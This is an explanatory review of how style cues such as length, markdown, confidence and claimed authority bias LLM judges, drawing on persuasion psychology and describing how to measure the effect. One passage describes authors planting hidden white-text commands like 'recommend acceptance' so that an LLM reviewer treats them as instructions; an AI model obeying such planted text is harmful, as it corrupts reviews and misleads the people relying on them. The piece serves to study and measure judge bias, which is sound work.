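# How writing style sways language models that judge text

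## What a language-model judge does, and what counts as style

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, used to score, accept or rank texts. These may be written by people, such as student essays or research papers, or by other models. Developers began using LLM judges because most open-ended questions have no answer key and human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics mostly counted the words that a text shared with a reference text, so a good answer in different words scored badly. An LLM judge can apply whatever criteria its user writes down and explain its verdict. But its verdict can also change when someone alters a text's fluency, formatting, confidence or claimed authorship without changing its content.

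Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process in one line:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

The text being judged is x. C is the context, mainly the prompt with its instructions, and ⊕ joins the two into one input. P is the model's probability distribution over what text comes next, and E is the verdict that the model generates from it, which may be a score, a label or a choice. So the judge receives the instructions, the claims and their wording in one string of words, with no separate channel for content, and its verdict is a continuation of that string.

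### One answer at a time, or two

Today's formats come largely from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues' *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In pointwise judging, which they call single answer grading, the model receives one question and one answer. They prompt the model to act as an impartial judge and consider the answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must then give a short explanation, followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a script can read.

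Suppose the question is what the central dogma of molecular biology is and who named it. The answer explains that cells copy DNA into RNA and translate RNA into proteins, and it credits Francis Crick with the name. The judge writes a few sentences about accuracy and depth, then gives a score, such as 8. The prompt doesn't define the difference between an 8 and a 7, and Zheng and colleagues expect such absolute scores to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

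In pairwise judging, the model receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the question asks for the total price of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One answer gave $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 calculated the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295 and judged the second answer correct. The right total is $280, which GPT-4 did produce when it was given the question alone. The error was made by a 2023 model, but it shows that an answer being judged can distort the judge's own calculation.

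Reference-guided judging gives the judge a known correct answer and is meant to keep it from accepting wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues approximated this by having GPT-4 solve each problem first and then adding its solution to the judging prompt. They tested ten maths questions, judging each with the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without the solution and in 3 of 20 with it.

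The formats can give conflicting results. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when comparing them side by side. Reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn to produce high-scoring ones, work pointwise. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes them as scoring each response independently, with the higher score counting as the preference.

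### Where the verdicts have consequences

Public leaderboards depend on these judges. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs an evaluation of 220 office-type tasks in which models produce finished files. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares the results in pairs, and the wins and losses go into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If the judges favor a certain layout, a model that uses it ranks higher.

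The effect can compound in training because a model learns to produce whatever its judge rewards. In *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini 3 Flash model checked each answer against about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt, and the resulting score served directly as the reward. Judging cost about $12 for fifty training steps. The mean score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. Developers also use judges to filter training examples.

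Schools and universities have begun to use language-model judges for marking, mostly with a teacher in charge. Tushara (2026) reports in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* that Singapore's education ministry has a tool called Markly that helps teachers give feedback on essays. The assessment company No More Marking has used AI judges to compare pupils' writing for over a year. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covers research that found AI marks too generous. A Cambridge-led team gave 761 real undergraduate essays to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. 张 (2026) reported in *学术评判中，“AI考官”能被委以重任吗*, for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that the models matched the human degree class only about half the time. They marked strong essays down and weak ones up, and all three gave higher marks to essays with more words,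 a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences.

Conferences already use language models in paper review, but official schemes stop short of letting a model decide. The AAAI-26 conference attached one labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who ran the scheme, report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that these reviews left out scores and recommendations, and that only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered their survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation. Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) state in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* that humans keep every consequential decision at that conference. Unofficial use is harder to measure. Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under a total ban on LLMs admitted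 to using one. Reviewers under the ban gave almost the same scores as reviewers allowed limited use, but this is only partly reassuring because so many in the first group ignored the ban.

If a model did decide, the outcome would depend heavily on which model it was. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current LLMs review 200 articles already published in leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all 200. Yet in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) rate AI-written reviews above those of well-paid human experts. The two results are compatible, since a review can be full of useful criticism and still end in an arbitrary recommendation.

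LLM judges also decide which proposals from automated research systems go forward. Generating a proposal takes almost no effort, but testing one takes computing time and people. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies these judges.

### A text as a pair

Ji and colleagues built a benchmark of scientific ideas around the distinction between substance and style. They write each idea as a pair (S, T). S is the substance, which includes the research problem, the proposed mechanism, the relations between variables and the verifiable contributions. T is the style, which covers verbosity, rhetorical strength, narrative structure, confidence and claims of novelty. The same notation can describe any text, with S as the claims and reasons that bear on the question being judged and T as how the text presents them.

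Let J be the judge's score. Someone rewrites the text so that T becomes T′ and S stays as it was. The effect of style is the difference

Δ = J(S, T′) − J(S, T)

and the ideal is that Δ stays at zero whatever T′ may be. A judge that gives every text a 7 meets this ideal perfectly and is useless, so the score must also move when S changes.

The definition is strict enough to exclude the Cambridge result on essays, because the team compared different essays by different students. A student with a wide vocabulary may also have read more and argued better. To show that vocabulary itself earned the marks, someone would have to rewrite the same essay in plainer words and have it marked again.

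Rewriting a text to change only its style can also change its substance. Ji and colleagues had people check 240 pairs of originals and supposedly style-only rewrites. The substance was intact in 92.5% of the pairs, and in 87.5% of those with the most heavily hyped rewrites. Those are good figures for a benchmark, but about one rewrite in thirteen still changed what the text said. Some features can't be separated into style and substance at all.

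Hedges are phrases such as "I think" or "probably" that lower the certainty a writer expresses. "The bridge will hold" and "the bridge will probably hold" are different claims, and an engineer with mixed evidence should make the second. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that judges tend to mark hedges down. This is clearly a fault when the judge only has to check whether the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, since "I think it's B" and "B" pick the same option. It is a worse fault when the judge is assessing how well the writer's confidence fits the evidence, because the judge is then penalising substance. A judge choosing the more useful of two answers could have a fair reason to prefer the firmer one, if its writer had grounds for being firm.

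Citations are even harder to assign to S or T, because the answer depends on a fact outside the text. A reference to a real article that supports the claim is a reason to believe it, but an invented reference looks exactly the same on the page, and a judge without a search tool cannot check whether the article exists. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that fake references sway both LLM and human judges. Human experts also miss them in practice. Cox and colleagues mention that an automated check found apparently non-existent references in papers that had passed review at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences.

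Clear layout helps a reader find things, so a judge of helpfulness may give it some credit, but how much is disputed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares identical content as plain prose and in markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. Two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two annotators and 30 pairs, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the judges reward layout well beyond its use to a reader. Sometimes, though, layout is part of the task. AA-Briefcase, a newer test from Artificial Analysis (2026), deliberately grades presentation quality alongside task success and analysis, because a client who orders a report wants one that is fit to circulate.

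The effect of length is easiest to isolate in an artificial case. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase every item, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. An answer on molecular biology, for example, then explained transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, praising its detail, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Newer judges also show this bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and roughly 0.13 for several MiniMax models. Outside such experiments, however, a longer answer is often longer because it includes another example or a necessary warning, which makes the effect of length hard to separate from that of content. The pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues has the same problem, since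 it lists "level of detail" among the merits to weigh and a few lines later tells the judge not to let length count.

Whether a judge should respond to style in each of these cases depends on what it was asked to grade. Li and colleagues list fluency and conciseness as ordinary grading criteria, next to factual accuracy. A judge told to grade fluency should respond to it, but the same response is an error if the judge was told to check the facts. Ji and colleagues had judges score ideas on five dimensions, and style affected the clarity scores most, at 1.185 on their index of style bias. Much of that effect may be legitimate, since some rewrites are clearer than others. Feasibility came next at 0.702, and that effect is not legitimate, because a grander introduction does not make an experiment easier to run.

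If a prompt asks only which answer is "better", the model has to draw the line between S and T itself. Consistent judgments don't show that it drew that line in the right place. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test, where all markers would agree but the marks would reveal little about how well a pupil writes. In the Cambridge study, the models gave the same essay almost the same mark every time, whatever they were rewarding.

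### Order, self-preference and planted commands

Verdicts can change for reasons other than style, such as the order in which the judge sees the answers. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 the same two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders. With answer A first, GPT-4 called A more detailed and praised its advice on dress and language. With B first, it called B more detailed and praised its advice on titles and eye contact. A simple precaution against this order effect is to run the judge in both orders and count a win only if it holds in both.

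Judging each pair of answers in both orders can offset position bias but not style bias, which is now far larger in some judges. *Judging the Judges* reports position bias of at most 0.04 in all five of its models, but a bias towards markdown of 0.40 to 0.76 in four of them (two from Google, one each from Anthropic and Meta) and 0.10 in GPT-4o. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* still finds an order effect in MiniMax-M2.7, which changes 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers are swapped. The papers may differ partly because of how they count, since a rate of changed verdicts includes flips in both directions, which cancel out in a net preference for one position.

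A judge's preference for its own output is harder to separate from style. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to settle the matter. A model might favour its own answers because of their phrasing, which would be a style effect, or because it shares the beliefs and mistakes in them. Testing this would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and Zheng and colleagues saw no easy way to do that. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) distinguishes the two at least in name, listing a fluency or style bias separately from self-enhancement.

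Hidden instructions affect a judge differently from style. An author might put the words "recommend acceptance" in white type on a white page, where a model can read them but a human reader can't see them. Because the text and the judge's instructions arrive as one string, the model may treat the planted line as one of its instructions. The line changes neither the paper's argument nor its presentation, so deleting it leaves S and T unchanged. This is why filtering can help against planted commands but not against fluent prose. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) confirms that automated reviewing remains open to adversarial manipulation, a term broad enough to cover both. A sentence like "experts agree that this answer is correct" is a borderline case, but it counts as framing, and therefore as style, because it addresses the question and gives the judge no order.

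## What persuasion research found about surface cues in people

Psychologists tested appeals to authority on people long before anyone tried them on language models. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* describes a 1963 experiment in which Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith had people rate passages of poetry, then told them that someone else admired passages they had disliked. The researchers told some people that the admirer was T. S. Eliot and others that it was a student at a not very distinguished college. More people changed their minds when they were told it was Eliot.

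Eliot's name is a peripheral cue, a feature that can change people's judgment without their examining the argument. Deferring to Eliot about poetry is reasonable, and nobody has time to check everything. So researchers asked when people rely on cues rather than the argument.

### Two routes to a verdict

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model explains when surface cues persuade people. In the model, "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments that bear on an issue. Someone who does a lot of it takes the central route and is persuaded only if the arguments hold up. Someone who does little takes the peripheral route and relies on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. The two routes are ends of a continuum, so a judgment can involve some of both.

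People need both motivation and ability to take the central route. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* gives the example of a juror who cares about the case but can't follow an expert's jargon, and so relies on the expert's credentials or confidence. Ability also depends on knowledge. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) expected that people who could recall little about a topic would have trouble criticising a message on it, and would therefore rely on cues such as its length.

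Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, draws much the same division. Systematic processing means working through the message. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right. Such rules save effort, but they sometimes lead people to accept conclusions they would have rejected on a closer look, or to reject ones they would have accepted. Chaiken therefore expects people to process systematically when being right matters more to them than saving effort. In the developed form of this heuristic-systematic model, people think only until they feel confident enough, and they can use both kinds of processing at once. Petty and Cacioppo, by contrast, expect cues to lose influence as elaboration rises. Researchers can rarely tell the two theories apart by experiment.

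One feature can also play several roles. Suppose a doctor has written an article about an operation. A tired reader may accept it because a doctor wrote it, using the credential as a cue. A reader about to have the operation may look into the doctor's qualifications and treat them as evidence. The credential might also make someone read more carefully or more favourably.

### The exam experiment

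The standard demonstration is Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman's *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). They told 145 University of Missouri undergraduates that their task was to rate recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Each student heard the same man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject.

Petty and colleagues varied three things independently:

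- **Personal relevance.** The change would come either next year or in ten years, long after the listener had left.
- **Source expertise.** The speech drew on a report either by a class at a local high school or by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, with a Princeton professor in the chair.
- **Argument quality.** There were always eight arguments. The strong ones cited data, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak ones leaned on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author who took an exam like this and now had a prestigious academic job.

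These are the average attitudes to the exam in standardised units, where higher means more favourable:

| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam was a year away, strong arguments produced about 1.1 units more agreement than weak ones, and the better source added about 0.1. When it was ten years away, strong arguments added about 0.3 and the better source about 0.7.

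The statistical evidence is less clear than the pattern suggests. Each group had only about 18 students, and the interaction between relevance and expertise barely passed the usual 5% threshold (F = 3.92). The evidence for an interaction between relevance and argument quality was stronger (F = 6.05, p < 0.02). Petty and colleagues also surveyed 18 students who had heard no speech, whose average was −0.18. The only groups that differed significantly from them were the two that had heard strong arguments about an exam due next year. So among listeners with little at stake, a speech credited to the Carnegie Commission was clearly more persuasive than one credited to a school class, but not clearly more persuasive than no speech at all.

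The students also wrote down every argument they could remember. Relevance did not affect how many they recalled, and those who recalled more did not agree more (r = 0.05 for strong arguments and −0.09 for weak ones). The uninterested students apparently took in the arguments as well as the others did but did not weigh them. By the same reasoning, an LLM judge may summarise an answer accurately without having evaluated it.

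Chaiken had published a similar study a year earlier, with less conclusive results. In the first experiment, 183 students (after exclusions) read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave either two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were swayed by the number of arguments but not by the man's likability, while the other students were swayed by his likability but not by the number of arguments. However, the interactions needed to show that the two groups differed were not significant (p = 0.24 and 0.25).

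A second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, did produce the interaction. When the proposed change was years away, one argument from a likable speaker moved opinion by 4.68 points on a 15-point scale, while five arguments from an unlikable speaker moved it by 2.18. When the change was near, the five arguments moved opinion slightly more than the one, but the difference was not significant.

Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments is itself a cue, since readers can notice it without thinking about the arguments themselves, so they kept the number at eight. Petty and Cacioppo later tested this directly in a 1984 experiment, summarised by Simply Psychology. Uninterested people found a longer list more persuasive almost regardless of its quality, but extra weak arguments did not make it more persuasive to interested people. The padded lists that GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 favoured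 in the previous section may have worked in a similar way.

Wording can change how much people think, as well as what they conclude. Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker found in 1981 that rhetorical questions made uninterested listeners think more about a message but disrupted the thinking of interested ones. So the same device can help or hurt an argument, depending on the audience.

### Ease and confidence

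A statement can seem truer merely because it is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and Schwarz (2020) lists popularity, trust, risk, truth and beauty among the judgments it affects. Wänke and Hansen (2015) write in *Relative Processing Fluency* that people respond to the experience of processing information as well as to its content.

*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) isolated the effect of ease of reading by using statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", which offer no argument to evaluate. 229 undergraduates saw 32 of these statements on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, and judged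 the others true at chance level.

Text colour has no bearing on where Osorno is, so this is strictly a style effect. It is small, at d = 0.13, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Repeating a statement has a much larger effect on how true people judge it to be, at d = 0.49 in Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis.

People seem to learn to associate ease of processing with truth, and they can learn the opposite. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained participants to associate fluency with falseness. The usual association with truth was harder to reverse when the training used repetition than when it used colour contrast.

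In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. The instructor either stood upright and spoke fluidly without notes or slumped and spoke haltingly from notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more and rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective, but they did not learn significantly more. Chaiken cites a 1976 finding by Miller and colleagues that faster speakers seemed more credible and persuaded more people. Miller and colleagues found no sign that speed worked by changing how well listeners understood the argument or by disrupting their objections.

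Confidence is a more reasonable cue, because people who know a subject often do sound surer about it. Psychologists call the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) looked at what happens when this heuristic fails. Confident witnesses generally seem more credible than hesitant ones. But an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and a less confident witness could then seem more credible. Once people had the facts, they apparently checked how well a witness's confidence matched them.

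People are also less impressed by authority when they have to rate an argument's quality. Deans-Browne and colleagues (2024) found that participants rated arguments from authority below even inconsistent ones, according to the replication record in FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*. But Hedrih's (2025) *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes three experiments in which prior beliefs about a political topic counted for more than the quality of the arguments. Agreement with human raters is therefore a doubtful standard for an LLM judge, at least on contested questions.

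### Replications and objections

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), the largest replication project to test the elaboration likelihood model, got a mixed result. It reran a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris that compared people by their need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking, rather than varying personal relevance. In the 1983 experiment, strong arguments did better than weak ones with everyone, and the gap was widest among people with a high need for cognition.

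Among the replication's 2,365 students, strong arguments still did better than weak ones, but the effect was far smaller. Partial eta squared (roughly, the share of variation that argument quality accounts for) was 0.033, compared with 0.59 in the original study. Need for cognition made no detectable difference to the size of this effect (p = 0.72). The replication's short questionnaire measured the trait less reliably than the original scale, but Ebersole and colleagues doubt that this alone could explain the lack of a difference in such a large sample.

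Luttrell, Petty and Xu then revised the procedure and recovered the original pattern, in which people who think more respond more to argument quality. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated the revised procedure at nine sites with 1,219 people. They also found this effect, but it was much smaller (f² = 0.025), and they could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one (p = 0.135). Neither replication tested whether people who think less respond more to cues, which is the half of the theory that matters most for style.

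The meta-analyses support the theory more strongly. Christopher Carpenter pooled 134 effects in 2015 and found that argument quality mattered more when people were thinking more. An older meta-analysis, Johnson and Eagly's *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (1989), separated three reasons why people care about an issue and found that they affected persuasion differently. When the issue affected people's own prospects, as in the Missouri experiment, strong arguments persuaded them more and weak ones somewhat less, though the effect for weak arguments was less consistent. When it touched their values, they became harder to persuade overall. When they were concerned about the impression they would make, they became slightly harder to persuade. Chaiken's first experiment fits this last case because the students expected to defend their opinions in an interview, which may be one reason its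 results were weaker.

The definition of a strong argument is also a problem. Petty and colleagues took their strong arguments from a pool that had mostly drawn favourable thoughts in a pretest, and their weak ones from a pool that had mostly drawn counterarguments. A strong argument in this research is therefore one that appeals to people who think about it, whether or not it is sound. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, add that the measure confuses an argument's strength with its valence. An argument for an exam might fail because the evidence is thin, or because it promises something students don't want.

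Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the two routes entirely. In their "unimodel", people reason from cues and arguments in the same way, treating both as evidence. Kruglanski (2020), in *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*, writes an argument as a syllogism. If products with a high ratio of quality to price are worth buying, and product X has such a ratio, then X is worth buying. An endorsement has the same form. If experts are usually right, and an expert recommends X, then X is probably worth buying.

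Kruglanski and Thompson argue that arguments and cues really differ in how much work they take to process. Earlier experiments paired long, complicated arguments with cues of a few words, so only motivated people got through the arguments. They argue that a cue such as a CV several pages long should sway only people who are thinking hard. This seriously challenges the labels "central" and "peripheral", but is less of a challenge to the practical finding that people who put in little effort rely on whatever is easiest to use.

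The most awkward criticism of the elaboration likelihood model is that it is difficult to refute. Under the theory, a feature can be a cue, an argument or a source of bias, so researchers can pick the role that fits the result. They also tend to infer how much people thought from the same results they are trying to explain. Anyone applying the theory to LLM judges would need to decide beforehand which feature counts as a cue and which conditions count as high elaboration.

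### How far the analogy holds for a language model

The premise about ability applies well to language models. A judge may lack the knowledge to check a claim, a search tool to look it up, or the room to work through a calculation. GPT-4's maths results in the previous section are consistent with this, since it accepted far fewer wrong answers when it could see a worked solution. But that experiment didn't vary style, so we can't tell from it whether surface cues also lost influence.

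The reasoning that a model writes before its verdict is roughly comparable to elaboration in people. Researchers can limit, extend or read this reasoning, which gives them an advantage over Petty and Cacioppo. But the written reasoning may not be what determined the verdict, and weak and strong judges use it differently.

Motivation has no clear counterpart in language models. The Missouri students cared about an exam that they might have to sit, which a model will never have to do. If an operator writes in the prompt that the decision is important, a model trained on human writing may produce something more careful, but it would be responding to an instruction, which isn't evidence that it has a stake in the outcome. A model also doesn't get tired or have other things to do. Chaiken's trade-off between effort and reliability still exists, but the operator makes it by deciding how much computing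 time to pay for.

In Chaiken's theory, though, heuristics are generalisations from experience, so a judge doesn't have to be lazy to acquire them. A model could learn the same ones from human writing, or from human ratings during training. If good answers in the training data were usually long and confident, a model could learn to prefer long, confident answers however carefully it reads. Extra effort might not correct this preference, because the rule itself would be at fault. Silva and colleagues' result suggests that different training could correct it, at least if models resemble people in this respect.

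Fluency is harder to apply to models, because in people it is a feeling of ease. The closest measurable thing in a model is the probability it assigns to each successive word, which tends to be high for conventional phrasing. Whether a model's verdict depends on this probability is an open question. A model that receives plain text gets no information about text colour.

Persuasion research also predicts that opinions based on arguments will last longer than opinions based on cues. Chaiken found some support for this when she phoned the students about ten days later. Among those who hadn't expected to discuss the topic, the likable speaker's influence had fallen from 2.59 points to 1.65. This prediction doesn't apply to LLM judges, which normally start afresh with each text and so keep no opinion between texts.

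### What the theory predicts for LLM judges

The effect of substance has the same form as Δ, the effect of style from the previous section. If J is again the judge's score and S⁻ is a weaker argument than S in the same style T, it is

Γ = J(S, T) − J(S⁻, T)

The Missouri experiment fits this notation if we replace the score with agreement and style with the source. Moving the exam from next year to ten years away lowered Γ from about 1.1 to 0.3 and raised Δ from about 0.1 to 0.7.

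If the theory applies to LLM judges, anything that makes checking easier should raise Γ and lower Δ. Examples are an easier question, a correct answer to compare with, a search tool or more room to reason. Both changes are needed, because if both numbers fall, the judge has merely become less responsive to everything.

The main rival explanation is that the judge has learned to treat a certain style as part of what makes an answer good. If so, Δ should be about as large on easy questions as on hard ones, and more reasoning might only produce better excuses for the same preference. Telling the judge that the decision is important is also a useful test, because the theory predicts that this should help only if it makes the judge check more.

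The unimodel differs in predicting that complicated cues, such as a page of publications or a dense list of references, should have more influence on judges that process a lot, because using these cues takes work. A simple cue, such as "Professor" before an author's name, should have the most influence on judges that process little. If strong judges resist the title but are swayed by the reference list, that would favour Kruglanski and Thompson's unimodel over Petty and Cacioppo's model.

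A judge that responds to confidence as Tenney and colleagues' participants did should favour a confident answer when it can't check the answer, but penalise a confident mistake more than a hesitant one when the error is plain. A judge that is given the correct answer and still scores a confident mistake above a hesitant one is doing worse than those participants.

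## How to measure the effect of style apart from content

As with the Cambridge essays, comparing the scores of different texts can't isolate the effect of style, because features tend to occur together. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give the example of a collection whose negative answers also contain more typos, so a scorer that ignores tone could still seem to prefer positive ones. To measure Δ, the effect of style alone, researchers have to create the comparison themselves.

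### Building matched pairs

A matched pair is two versions of a text with the same content but different styles. Suppose a plain paragraph explains that leaves turn yellow in autumn because chlorophyll breaks down and leaves other pigments visible. The experimenter keeps the content and changes one cue, for example by adding headings and bold type, then gives the judge both versions with the same instructions.

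Changing only one cue is hard. A more confident version of a text, for example, usually has both fewer hedges and more boosters, which are words such as "clearly" that express more certainty. *Style over Substance?* (2026) varied the two together in 504 research papers, which could not show which of them mattered. It then separated them with small edits to the rewritten versions. The reviewers were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Adding hedges to the confident version lowered the scores from all three, but removing its boosters made a significant difference only with Claude.

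Rewriting a text to change one feature also changes others by accident, so the experiment needs a control. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos into 30% of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each of these reviews to start with a consonant. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and a reward model gave it −7.6. The rewrite began "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and got −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the higher score can't be attributed to removing the vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to restore the opening "It", the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore correctly shows no effect.

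A plain paraphrase does a similar job with less work. The experimenter has the same model rephrase the text without adding the cue, then compares the cued version with this paraphrase instead of the original. Both controls rely on assumptions that may not hold. Reber and colleagues prove that their double rewrite works if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the cue. The first condition fails if a model invents facts when it lengthens a text but removes fewer when it shortens one. The paraphrase control assumes that a model told only to rephrase makes the same accidental changes as a model told to rephrase in a grander style.

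In pairwise judging, the experimenter also has to show each pair in both orders and average the results. *Judging the Judges* adds pairs of identical answers, so any preference must come from position.

Researchers then need to check that the edits didn't change the meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the task was to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Three annotators read 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and answered only whether the second claimed more than the evidence allowed. Chen and colleagues kept a type of edit only if the annotators agreed on it at least 75% of the time. They also used separate families of models to write, check and judge the edits, because a model that judges its own edits may miss the same things both times.

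Some cues can be tested without rewriting the answer. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) left the answers unchanged and attached labels to them, including appeals to authority and popularity. This rules out accidental changes to the answers, but a label might be a good reason to rate an answer differently. To check this, human raters scored the same answers with and without the labels. The study used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than some margin, here 0.30 points on the rating scale. The data ruled out a larger difference for all four kinds of label tested. An ordinary significance test would not have been enough, since it may find no difference only because there were too few raters. It is much easier to defend calling a change in a judge's score a bias if the human ratings don't change.

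Finally, the judge's instructions must stay fixed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges ten questions under two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, with 20 trials each. The majority verdict changed with the wording for 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. An experimenter who adjusts the prompt halfway through could easily mistake such a change for an effect of style.

### Counting changed verdicts

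The verdict switch rate is the share of verdicts that change in either direction when the experimenter adds a cue. The verdict shift is their net movement towards the answer with the cue. If m₊ is the share that moves towards that answer and m₋ the share that moves away from it, then

verdict switch rate = m₊ + m₋

verdict shift = m₊ − m₋

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which introduced the switch rate, shows how far it can differ from the shift in average score. In one of its tests, Llama-3-70B judged 153 wrong answers before and after phrases such as "very confidently" were added. It accepted five answers it had rejected before and rejected three it had accepted. The switch rate was therefore about 5%, but the acceptance rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Comparing average scores would show almost no effect, even though the phrase could still change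 the result for an individual answer.

The switch rate has the opposite weakness. It doesn't show which way verdicts moved, and it includes changes that would have happened anyway, because many judges give different verdicts on the same input. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) corrected for this when testing how 25 judges respond to reworded instructions. They ran each item twice under each wording and compared the agreement between wordings with the judge's agreement with itself. The same correction works for a style cue. If a judge changes 6% of its verdicts on a simple repeat and 15% when the cue is present, about 9 percentage points are attributable to the cue.

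The correction fails for very erratic judges. A judge that accepts or rejects at random changes half its verdicts with or without the cue, so subtracting one rate from the other makes it look perfectly stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from a judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on a task. They also warn against treating models from one company as independent evidence, because those models share training data and methods. When they grouped the judges by company, two of their four claims no longer held.

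For pairs with the same content, where the right verdict is a tie, there is no need for a "before" measurement. *Judging the Judges* uses a signed bias score:

b = P(prefers the cued text) − P(prefers the other)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A judge that picks the formatted version in 75 of 100 pairs, the plain one in 15, and calls 10 ties scores 0.60. A judge that picks the formatted version 60 times and calls 40 ties also scores 0.60, though it is correct far more often. A score of zero can come from a judge that always declares a tie or from one that strongly prefers formatting on half the topics and strongly dislikes it on the rest. Researchers should report the ties and break the score down by topic.

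Measures with the same name may use different formulas. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for every judge it tested, while *Judging the Judges* reports scores as high as 0.44 for a different set of models. These scores are on different scales, so their ratio isn't meaningful. The first figure also depends on one prompt and one definition based on differences in length, and *Reliability without Validity* warns against concluding that verbosity bias is solved.

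### Telling leniency from poor discrimination

If adding a cue makes a judge accept more answers, the judge may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may just have a lower threshold for accepting any answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities with signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology.

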